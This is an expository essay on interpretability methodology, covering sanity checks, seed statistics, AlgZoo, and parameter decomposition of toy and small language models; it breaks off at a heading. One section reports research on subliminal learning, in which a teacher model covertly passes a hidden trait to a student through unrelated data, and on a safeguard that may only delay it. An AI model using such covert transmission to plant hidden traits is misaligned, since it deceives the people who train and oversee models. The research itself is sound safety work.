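If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is gone. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into two tests. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new explanation with the original at each step. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a fresh network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. This network can only have memorised its training set and does no better than guessing on new images. An explanation that looks the same for this network and for a properly trained one can't describe the relation between images and labels.

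Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation was also among the methods that did no better than a random ranking of pixels in ROAR, so it failed two quite different tests.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. With much of an ImageNet network randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird in the method's map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed close to the original. But many scores had changed sign, and when pixels were ranked by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Whether the method passes depends on how similarity is measured, so the measure should also be chosen before looking at the results.

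The two tests also require different amounts of training. Randomising weights requires none, so the team could use a large image network it had downloaded. Shuffling labels requires a new training run for each network, and the team did that only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format. Neither test can show that an explanation is correct. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so it must change when they do. A map can also depend on the weights and still misdescribe what the network does with them.

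A method that passes at a small stage may fail at the next one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders by fitting them to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and to copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each sampled dictionary entry based on the text that activated it, and the score measured how well the description identified the tokens on which the entry was active.

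Bricken and colleagues found that scores of this kind separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues likewise found relatively low scores for random copies of the smallest Pythia model. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and for the largest model the trained and random results overlapped. A team that had made this comparison only on a small transformer would have kept trusting the score at sizes where it was no longer evidence that the model had learned anything.

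The scores fell nearly to chance when Heap and colleagues fed the model fresh random noise in place of each token, so they had some meaning. Dictionary entries from random networks tended to respond to only one or a handful of tokens, which made them easy to describe. In trained networks, but not in random ones, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. Counting how many different tokens activate an entry therefore picks up a difference that the standard score misses. The randomised comparison is worth repeating at every stage. For a sparse autoencoder, this requires fitting a second explainer but not training another subject model.

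#### How many seeds are enough

Suppose a method succeeds in every one of n runs, each with a different seed. If its true success rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Rates for which this probability is below 5 per cent are hard to believe after such a streak, so the lowest rate still compatible with the evidence, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is

p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes in a row | Lowest plausible success rate |
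|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A method that fails on almost half of all seeds could still succeed in five runs out of five. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 per cent takes 59 successful runs in a row. On digit classifiers, those runs take seconds or minutes. At Puro-2B's price of $6,900 a run, they would cost about $407,000, which is a good reason to find out at the small stage whether the successes were luck.

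The formula assumes that the team fixed the definition of success in advance and reports every run. It also applies only to the recipe the team ran, so fifty-nine successes on digits put no lower limit on the success rate in a language model, where the seeds may matter more.

### From a large model back to a small one

Researchers sometimes work in the opposite direction, finding an effect in a large model and then looking for it in a small one. The clearest example is subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student through unrelated output. The researchers who found it in GPT-4 worried at first that they were fooling themselves. More experiments on language models convinced them that the effect was real, but they were still not sure they understood it. *omniscaling to mnist* reports that they first got digit classifiers to pass on a bias towards answering 0, and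 then got a more impressive result, in which the student learned to recognise all ten digits.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the full version with 100 seeds. The network has about 270,000 weights and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and trains on images of pure noise to reproduce only the teacher's three extra outputs. Its training data includes no digits, labels or teacher scores for the ten classes. The student averaged 55 per cent accuracy on real digits, where guessing would give about 10.

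Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain how this can happen. The extra outputs and the digit scores share the network's earlier layers, so training on one changes the other. Take an idealised case in which teacher and student each make a single small update, and let g be the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit scores. The student's own digit scores then change by approximately

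−c M Mᵀ g,

where c is a positive constant and M is a matrix describing how an update made through the extra outputs alters the digit scores. To first order, the effect on the loss is −c gᵀM Mᵀg, which equals −c times the squared length of Mᵀg. A squared length can't be negative, so copying the meaningless outputs either improves the student's digit recognition or leaves it unchanged. One of the two matrices comes from the teacher's update and the other from the student's, and they match in this way only because both networks started from the same weights. Without that match nothing fixes the sign.

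The prediction is easy to check on digits. In their version of the experiment, Li and colleagues got 75 per cent accuracy with a shared starting point and 9.5 per cent with different ones. Accuracy stayed at chance when they froze the shared layers and reached 73 per cent when they updated only those layers.

Real training takes many steps, and the single-step argument doesn't guarantee that the two updates keep pointing the same way. Kitkana and Arora found that the update that copies the extra outputs and the update that would improve digit recognition were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78 per cent of steps. When they removed any positive overlap from each update, the student copied the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent. This is strong evidence that the overlap caused the student's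 gains in digit recognition. Getting it required computing the digit-recognition gradient throughout training, over 100 seeds, which takes little compute only because the network is so small.

Results varied widely by seed, with individual students scoring from 26 to 76 per cent. Every student scored well above chance, so the effect doesn't depend on a lucky seed, but its size in any one run does. Kitkana and Arora also tried a safeguard called liminal training, which at first penalises the student for moving away from its original outputs and then gradually lifts the penalty. Average accuracy fell from 55 to 49 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 10 points in each condition. If the scores follow a bell curve and the runs are independent, a researcher comparing one run with the safeguard and one without would find higher accuracy in the safeguarded run about a third of the time.

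The digit experiments showed why a shared starting point matters, but researchers disagree about how far the rest of the explanation applies to language models. Li and colleagues argue that the same mechanism operates in digit classifiers and language models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on number sequences generated by a version of the model with a hidden preference for cats. After training, the copy named the cat as its favourite animal in 91 per cent of answers, up from 3 per cent. Their theory predicts that unstructured inputs transmit traits best. Noise did work better than real digits in the classifiers, and number sequences worked far better than medical questions in Qwen (91 against 34 per cent). But random gibberish, which has less structure than number sequences, reached only 63 per cent, which the theory doesn't obviously predict.

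In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give an account specific to language models. They find that the teacher's preference is largely a steering vector, a single direction added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. Cancelling the change along that direction in the trained student removed more than half of the acquired preference. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the training data prevented nearly all of it.

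Blank and colleagues also found that the effect in language models depends on conditions that the digit experiments had not revealed. In digit classifiers, the effect appears with various training algorithms, even after a single step of the simplest one, stochastic gradient descent. In the language models, it appeared only with algorithms such as Adam that scale the update for each weight separately, and only when training updated a small set of weights added to the student instead of all the student's own weights. Another group reports producing the effect with carefully tuned gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

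Liminal training is the most important case for staging. Earlier work had reported that it suppresses subliminal learning in small language models, but on digits it mostly delayed the effect. Kitkana and Arora suspect that a delay also explains the earlier success. If they are right, the digit experiment exposed a weak safeguard, but if liminal training does work in language models, a team that screened it on MNIST would have wrongly rejected it. Testing this requires longer runs on language models, with enough seeds to tell whether liminal training prevents subliminal learning or only delays it.

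## Which simple tasks tell a researcher something

Whether a small test separates good ideas from bad ones depends partly on the task. One reply to *omniscaling to mnist* argues that MNIST is too easy for this. Logistic regression nearly solves it with no hidden neurons, just by computing a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and picking the digit with the highest sum. A network that learns such an easy task may compute little worth explaining. The reply also argues that many good ideas work only above some minimum difficulty, so researchers who screen on MNIST will discard them. Other ideas work only on MNIST and similarly easy datasets. Training on a slightly harder dataset would take hardly any longer, because most of the time needed to train a digit classifier is overhead.

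Greydanus designed MNIST-1D partly because MNIST barely distinguishes simple models from better ones. Each example is a sequence of 40 numbers, which a program generates from one of ten templates that resemble digits when plotted as a line. The program pads the template, shifts it by a random amount, rescales it, and adds noise and a slope. Greydanus also tested models on a version with the 40 positions shuffled.

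| Dataset | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| MNIST-1D | 32% | 68% | 94% |
| MNIST-1D, shuffled | 32% | 68% | 56% |

Hidden layers improve on the accuracy of a weighted sum of pixels by only five or six percentage points on MNIST, but the convolutional network beats the weighted sum by 62 points on MNIST-1D. Part of that gain comes from applying the same weights at every position, which helps the network recognise a pattern that has moved. Scrambling the positions removes this advantage, and the convolutional network then does worse than the fully connected one, which doesn't use the order of the inputs.

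These accuracies support the claim that MNIST is easy to solve, but not that a digit classifier is easy to explain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an attempt that went badly, in which the interpretability team began its work on learned dictionaries with MNIST networks because it expected them to be easier than language models. The networks had one to three layers, each with 16 to 64 neurons. A digit classifier with no hidden layer is simple to analyse because each pixel counts for or against each digit, but with even one hidden layer, the neurons looked inscrutable.

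The dictionaries did produce readable features, most of which corresponded to one way of drawing a particular digit and raised that digit's score. The team found no features for parts of digits, such as edges or loops. It also couldn't tell whether the features were real units of the network's computation or just clusters of similar images. If a network has a definite number of features, the error should fall quickly as the dictionary grows to that size, then slowly. The team didn't see this pattern. A low error required either about as many features as there were images or many active features for each image. The team eventually gave up on MNIST and moved to language models.

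One possible reason for the trouble is superposition. Another, which Anthropic also raised, is that small networks may not contain clean abstractions at all. A good method would then fail on MNIST because there was nothing for it to find, and the researcher could not tell that this was why. This is a more serious problem with MNIST than its being too easy, and a harder image dataset would not necessarily fix it.

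### What the researcher knows in advance

Four kinds of task are common first choices, and they differ in how much the researcher knows before looking inside the network.

| First task | Known in advance | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | The correct label for each image | A rule that produces the label, and the mechanism |
| Algorithmic task, such as modular addition | The exact function | The mechanism, and the variety of natural data |
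| Network compiled from a program | The function and the mechanism | Weights that came from training |
| Tiny language model | The token that came next in the text | A rule, the mechanism, and most abilities of large models |

Algorithmic tasks let a researcher check every possible input, and sometimes every case of an intervention. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) uses networks with six hidden units that read six binary digits and report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The researchers ran a network on two three-digit beginnings, copied the values of some hidden units from one run into the other, and then fed in three more digits. If the copied units carry the odd-or-even information, the answer should follow the beginning they came from. Two beginnings and an ending have only 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so the researchers could calculate exactly how often an intervention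 succeeds. In a language model, they would have to estimate this from a sample.

Knowing which function a network was trained to compute doesn't tell a researcher how the network computes it. Some networks that do modular addition use the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, while others use a different procedure called Pizza. A network may not even have learned the function. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes work on a puzzle from Stephen Casper, who supplied a transformer and asked others to find both the rule behind its training labels and the mechanism it used. The solvers worked out how the network assigned labels but never recovered the rule. They argued that the network hadn't learned the rule, so studying the network could not reveal it.

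Compiling a network avoids this uncertainty. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows what each part is for. A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows what such weights can look like. In Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, a solver found that the network's last layers checked whether 16 whole numbers matched 16 stored ones. For an incoming number v and a stored number x, they computed

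ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The final neuron added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it was active only if all 16 matched.

A method that fails to recover a mechanism this explicit has a clear problem. Success is weaker evidence, because the method may depend on weights as tidy as 1, −2 and 1, which training rarely produces. Training the compiled network further can make it more like an ordinary trained network. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) starts from weights that implement a known algorithm and restricts later training to keep the network close to them. But the more freely the network learns, the less certain the researcher can be that the original algorithm still describes it.

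Tiny language models have the opposite strengths. For work on language, *omniscaling to mnist* recommends TinyStories and SimpleStories, two collections of simple stories. Even these are made of discrete words, and any one sentence contains only a few of them, so a method that looks for rarely active features has a reasonable chance of finding some. However, the researcher has no known answer to compare them with, and a very small model may lack the kind of feature that matters in a large one. When Anthropic moved from a one-layer transformer to an eight-layer one, the features in the last layer looked much like those in the one-layer model, often responding to a single token and predicting a plausible next one. More abstract features, such as one for text with strong negative emotion, appeared in earlier layers. The one-layer model could not have shown whether the method finds features like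 these.

These tasks complement one another. A compiled network can test whether a method recovers a mechanism. A trained algorithmic network can test whether the method still works when the weights are messy, and a tiny language model can test whether it still finds anything useful on natural text.

### AlgZoo and the second-largest number

A network can be very hard to explain even when its algorithmic task is trivial for a person. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small recurrent networks and transformers trained on such tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32.

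ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 5, 9, 7, the correct answer is the third position. A recurrent network reads one number at a time and carries a set of values, its hidden state, from each step to the next. With d hidden neurons, the hidden state h starts at zero and changes with each new number x according to

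new h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x),

where W_hh and W_hi are tables of weights. After the last number, a third table, W_oh, turns h into one score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. For a list of n numbers, the network has d + d² + nd weights.

The smallest version has two neurons and ten weights, and takes two numbers as input. After analysing the trained network, ARC hand-wrote weights that do the task perfectly. The first neuron adds the new number and the second subtracts it. Each neuron also subtracts its own previous value and adds the other's. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the second neuron minus the first.

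On the input (2, 1), the calculation runs as follows.

1. The number 2 arrives. The neurons receive 2 and −2, and ReLU turns these into the hidden state (2, 0).
2. The number 1 arrives. The first neuron receives −2 + 0 + 1 = −1 and the second receives 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, so the hidden state becomes (0, 1).
3. The scores are 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The network picks the second position, which holds the smaller number.

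The same steps work for any pair. Whatever the sign of the first number x₀, the neurons receive x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁ at the second step. These are also the final scores, so the first position scores higher when x₁ is larger and the second scores higher when x₀ is larger.

### Two standards of understanding

The trained ten-weight network follows nearly the same pattern but gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. For ARC, explaining a network means deriving a figure like this from its weights, and ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Researchers usually measure a network's accuracy by running it on many random inputs and counting the correct answers, which assumes that untested inputs behave like the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate cannot rely on that assumption. It can still be very crude, such as a guess of 10 per cent accuracy for a network that chooses among ten options.

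To estimate the accuracy of the ten-weight network, ARC looked at the difference between the two scores. This difference has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive constants a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane contains the input. In four regions, the constants guarantee the right answer. The other two surround the line x₀ = x₁, and in them the network would be perfect only if a₀ and a₁ were equal. The two constants differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network is wrong in two thin slivers beside the line, which together cover an angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full turn is 2π radians, so about one random pair in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 falls in the slivers. The measured error rate is very close to this.

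ARC judges such estimates by two standards. Under one, an estimate passes if its average squared error is no larger than that of random sampling with the same amount of compute. The estimate for the ten-weight network passes easily, because a few operations replace tens of thousands of test inputs.

The stricter standard, surprise accounting, counts the coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions adds 4 more, and finding them equal to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 in each of the other two, for a total of 40 bits. Any surprise left in the accuracy would also be added, but here it is close to zero. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation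 used to select its weights.

Nobody has measured that second number exactly. ARC says only that 40 bits plausibly matches it, since training probably had to make the constants nearly equal. So even for ten weights, the claim of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

### Where understanding runs out

The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region separately is no longer a good explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps and each check adds surprise. ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries among the weights, and the resulting estimates roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a handmade version that is right 99.99 per cent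 of the time.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate as good as sampling? | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Yes, far better | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No | No |

In the network with 432 weights and 16 neurons, ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions. Two neurons together track the largest number so far. One holds the maximum up to the previous step (or zero, if every number was negative), and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. If the list begins 3, 5, 4, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), and the sum is always the current maximum. Three more neurons each compute a maximum and subtract the latest number from it. One uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, while the other two each leave out one recent number. Leaving a number out changes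 the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the result is then the second-largest.

ARC extended this idea into a handmade network with 22 neurons that is right 99 per cent of the time, but this network doesn't explain the trained one. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones, and most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections. The descriptions of the five neurons are only approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complex neurons. ARC therefore had a partial account of the mechanism but could not use it to estimate accuracy well.

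Sampling is hard to beat at this size. One pass through the network takes about 5,800 operations, so testing 1,000 random lists takes under 6 million, which is trivial. The result is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, and a mechanistic estimate has to be as accurate with the same amount of computation. It also has to do this repeatedly, since one estimate could be close by luck. ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the network's accuracy, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different seeds would be better but needs more training runs. ARC supplies five more networks of the same design for testing.

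### Later attempts

Readers of the post attempted the challenge, and one found that the inputs to four of the neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation, though less in some subsets of the data. It did not explain most of the other neurons or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

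Another reader, Martin Keane, set every number in the input except the largest two to zero, and the network then got every answer right. Its hidden state followed a spiral over time, and the output weights converted the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller adjustment indicated whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. This reduces the calculation to a separate linear formula for each pair of positions.

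This is progress on the mechanism. In a further reply, someone asked whether it could be turned into an estimate of accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane was unsure whether the linear formulas did this. The formulas cover lists in which only two numbers matter, and the network makes no mistakes on those. It gets 4.7 per cent of full lists wrong, so those mistakes must come from the other eight numbers, which the simplification removes.

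ARC has since made progress on a different kind of network. Its May 2026 paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, studies untrained, fully connected networks with random weights. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, these networks have about 330,000 weights, more than 700 times as many as the recurrent network on which ARC failed. The new method estimates a network's average output without running the network, and sometimes matches the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often takes longer than sampling, however, because ARC has not optimised the code.

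The method assumes that activations roughly follow bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them. That works for random weights, but training can make specific, more complicated departures important, and the method cannot yet identify which ones to track. The contrast with AlgZoo suggests that learned structure is a bigger obstacle than size. A researcher at ARC wrote in June 2026 that the group did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

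### How the standard decides when to move up

Under either of ARC's standards, research on trained recurrent networks should stay somewhere between 32 and 432 weights. Networks of that size cost almost nothing to train, so training cost is not the reason for the limit. ARC argues that researchers probably need to find it easy to understand networks with a few hundred weights before they can fully understand language models with billions. Language models can also do the AlgZoo tasks, so a complete account of a language model would have to include how it does them.

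That argument applies to researchers who want a complete account, and ARC's version of one is unusual. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand, provided that an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. Someone who wants a description that people can read might disagree with ARC in either direction about whether to accept an explanation. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by removing frequencies, which was enough for their purpose without comparing it against sampling.

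Another possible standard is a working program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trained recurrent networks on algorithmic tasks and automatically converted what the networks had learned into Python code. The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve when asked to write the program itself. Success is easy to check because a researcher can run the code on new inputs. Solving about half the tasks already shows clearly where the method works, so the researchers could reasonably try harder tasks before solving the rest.

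The test for moving on from a simple task therefore has to match the claim the method will support at the next stage. If researchers want to account for everything a network does, they have reason to stay on the simple task while part of a 432-weight network is unexplained, because a larger network will probably contain more of whatever they could not explain. If they only want to find one feature or predict one behaviour, they can leave most of a small network unexplained, as long as the method finds the feature or predicts the behaviour correctly where the answer is known. Researchers disagree about which aim interpretability should have, so they also disagree about whether Anthropic's team left MNIST too early.

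## Parameter decomposition: from toy models to a small language model

Researchers working on parameter decomposition moved to larger models long before they could explain everything a small network does. Between January 2025 and April 2026, a group at Apollo Research and later at the interpretability company Goodfire took the method from toy models to a complete, though small, language model, changing it at every stage. The model being studied is already trained, so fitting the decomposition takes the most compute.

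The starting assumption is that a network doesn't use all of its weights every time. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may span several layers, but they should matter only on inputs that call for it. On any other input, a researcher could remove them without changing the output. The method looks for such parts without being told what they are, and a good set of parts has four properties:

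- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Each part is simple.
- Removing the parts that an input doesn't need leaves the output intact.

In the later versions of the method, each part belongs to a single weight matrix W and has the simplest form a matrix can take:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ,

where the sum runs over the parts c, and U_c and V_c are vectors. When an input x arrives, V_cᵀx is one number, which measures how far x points in the direction that the part reads. The part then adds that multiple of its writing direction, U_c, to the output. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which the method needs if the network stores features in superposition.

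The equation has infinitely many solutions. For example, any matrix is a sum of matrices that each keep one of its columns and have zeros elsewhere. The other three properties are needed to identify the solution that reflects how the network computes, and most of the changes between stages concern how to enforce those properties.

### Toy models with an expected answer

In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the January 2025 version, each part was a full set of weights for the whole network, not yet the rank-one form used later. At every training step, APD used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output, kept the highest-scoring parts and ran the network on those alone. It then adjusted the parts to bring this output closer to the original network's output. One penalty kept the sum of the parts close to the original weights, and another favoured parts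 of low rank.

Braun and colleagues tried APD on three toy models where they had good reason to expect a particular answer. The simplest compresses five input features into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. Each column of its weight matrix carries one feature and matters only when that feature is present, so APD should split the matrix into its columns. The cosine between each column and its best-matching part, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, averaged 0.998. It averaged 0.996 in a larger version with 40 features and 10 dimensions. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could not have passed this test, because it gives at most two parts for the smaller model. APD's parts were too short, though, at about 89 per cent of the correct length in the smaller model and 94 per cent in the larger one.

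Another toy model computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD found a part for each function. To check this, the team repeatedly removed half of the parts. The output barely changed when the part for the current input was kept, but the error rose sharply when that part was removed. However, some parts also contained a piece of a second function. This mixing was more common when the team spread the same task over two layers of 25 neurons each.

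These are good results, but the answers were less certain than those of a compiled network because the weights came from training. Braun and colleagues call the columns "reasonable candidates" for the true mechanisms. They also could not establish exactly how the network with 50 neurons computed its 100 functions.

Fitting the smallest toy model, which had five features, was more fragile than fitting the version with 40, and it worked only after an adjustment that didn't help anywhere else. Braun and colleagues suspect that crowding five features into two dimensions creates too much interference between them. APD often took extensive tuning to find the right solution, but a team that tested only this model would have thought the method even more delicate than it was.

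Memory use was the other obstacle to scaling to a larger model. Each part took as much memory as the subject model, so if the number of parts grows in proportion to the number of weights N, total memory grows as N².

### Rank-one parts and random removal

The group's next version, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), also from 2025, introduced the rank-one form. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one part of it needs just two vectors of 768 numbers, or 1,536 numbers. The saving is largest when there are many parts. In the language model the group later decomposed, the matrices they split into parts have about 28 million weights, and there are 38,912 parts. Storing each part as a full-size copy of these matrices would take 1.1 trillion numbers, compared with about 121 million in rank-one form.

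SPD also replaced APD's way of choosing parts. A second network learns to give each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each input, and a penalty pushes these values down. To check them, SPD multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays in full. A part with g = 0 may stay, go, or shrink to any fraction of its size, and the output should remain the same. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to the game of Jenga, in which players look for blocks that they can take out while the tower stays up.

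SPD removes random fractions of the unneeded parts because removing them all at once would let a useless decomposition pass. Bushnaq and colleagues construct an example. It has one part for each training example, with weights chosen to give the right output on that example, and the part is treated as unneeded everywhere else. One last part makes up the difference so that the sum is correct. With all the unneeded parts removed, the output is perfect on every example, even though the parts are a lookup table and have nothing to do with how the network computes. If random fractions of the unneeded parts remain, they interfere and make the output wrong, so the lookup table fails the test.

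SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in a range of toy models, including some that act on features in superposition. But when the penalty on importance was too strong, it split single mechanisms into spurious pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to an implementation detail that let the multipliers fall slightly below zero. Preventing this largely eliminated the splitting.

### An induction circuit and two facts about sport

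Transformers posed a new problem for SPD because the importance of a part of the model can depend on a word's position in the text. In the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more for what follows, but SPD's importance network processed each position separately and couldn't distinguish the two. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) added a small attention layer to the importance network so that its output could depend on the surrounding words.

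They tested the change on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Its input was a sequence of tokens drawn from a set of 128, with a special token appearing once at a random position and again at the end. The model had to repeat the token that had followed the special token's first appearance. The task requires the two-step circuit from Barez and colleagues' example, which marks each token with the one before it and then looks up the right mark.

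The decomposition recovered these steps. For five of the six matrices, it used a single part each, almost always active at the position where the circuit requires it. It used 11 parts for the matrix that copies the token's identity, presumably because one direction can't distinguish 128 tokens. The reduced network's outputs nearly matched the original's, but its first-layer attention differed noticeably, so similar outputs did not guarantee that every internal step matched.

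Christensen and Smith then moved to GPT-2 small, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe the work as covering only part of that model. Christensen and Smith used only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. This made the run manageable, but two sentences use so little of the model that the decomposition can add new computation to the unused weights instead of finding what is already there. To prevent this, they replaced only a random subset of the matrices at a time, so that each replacement had to work alongside original weights.

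The result was 96 active parts. Two in the first layer were active only for Bryant and one only for Woods. Suppressing either athlete's parts in the original model made it much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on its answer for the other athlete. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked about golf. The suppression results show that the parts affect the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the parts store the fact, because earlier work found that researchers can edit a fact in places that don't store it.

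GPT-2 small was also the first of these models without an expected answer, because nobody had a list of its mechanisms to compare with the 96 parts. Christensen and Smith add that the true mechanisms are hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that most of their evidence comes from ablations.

### A complete language model

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all four layers of a language model with 67 million weights, using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They had first got the method working on toy models and a smaller model trained on simple stories. They left out the token embeddings, which hold more than half of the weights, and split the remaining 24 matrices. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available parts, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in the text.

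#### Why random removal was no longer enough

Random removal was enough for many toy models, but at this scale it failed to rule out bad decompositions. Random removal measures the average damage, but the fourth property concerns every combination of unneeded parts. In a language model the error is never exactly zero, so the average can hide combinations whose removal does great damage.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of supposedly unneeded parts, and in each pair one part raises a score by 10 and the other lowers it by 10. Removing all 200 parts changes nothing. Removing a random fraction of each part typically changes the score by only about 41, because the errors mostly cancel. Removing only the parts that lower the score raises it by 1,000, but a random draw would almost never produce that combination.

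Alongside the random test, VPD has an adversary that uses gradients to adjust the fractions r so that they damage the output as much as possible, and the decomposition has to withstand this. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical version without the adversary. It did much worse, especially when nearly all of each unneeded part was removed. Random draws seldom test that case, because thousands of random fractions almost always average about one half.

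The difference matters when researchers trace a circuit. On a text with an open angle bracket, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. This fell to 0.015 when the team removed the relevant attention outputs in one layer of the original model. In the extracted circuit, the same removal had no visible effect when all the parts outside the circuit were absent. When the adversary controlled those parts, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the original model's result. Testing only with those parts absent would have led the team to conclude that the attention outputs were unnecessary.

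An adversary with complete freedom would make the test too strict, though. Circuits in superposition add a little noise even when idle, which normally cancels out. The adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise has one sign, and so break a decomposition that most people would accept. When evaluating a decomposition, the team therefore makes the adversary choose one set of fractions for a whole batch of texts.

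#### How much of the model the parts reproduce

| Parts left in the model | Prediction loss | Training at which the original had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows that the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12 per cent of its training when it runs only on the parts it supposedly needs. The short description therefore leaves out much of what the model learned later. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries did slightly worse, at 10 per cent, when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, but the two models are too different for a close comparison.

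The decomposition also has limited resistance to the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output distribution moved from the original, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, so removing some combinations of "unneeded" parts wrecks the output. The team thinks much better resistance is possible, but says it doesn't know how much is necessary.

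#### What the decomposition cost

The formula C = 6ND gives an estimate of training compute from the published settings. The subject model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,024 texts of 512 tokens, or about 52 billion tokens, which takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The decomposition used only 13 billion tokens, but its importance network is a transformer with about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the subject model. Training that network alone takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The random and adversarial tests require several more passes through the subject model at every step, which could roughly double that.

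Explaining this model therefore took perhaps four times as much arithmetic as training it. At the speed Steerling-8B reached, that is only about ten days on one A100, though it would take longer in practice because small networks use a GPU less efficiently. But the full study needed at least ten decompositions of the same model, to compare results with other seeds, with more and fewer parts, and without the adversary. Moving to another model usually means retuning several settings, especially the penalty on importance and the learning rates of the decomposition and its adversary.

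### The comparison with transcoders

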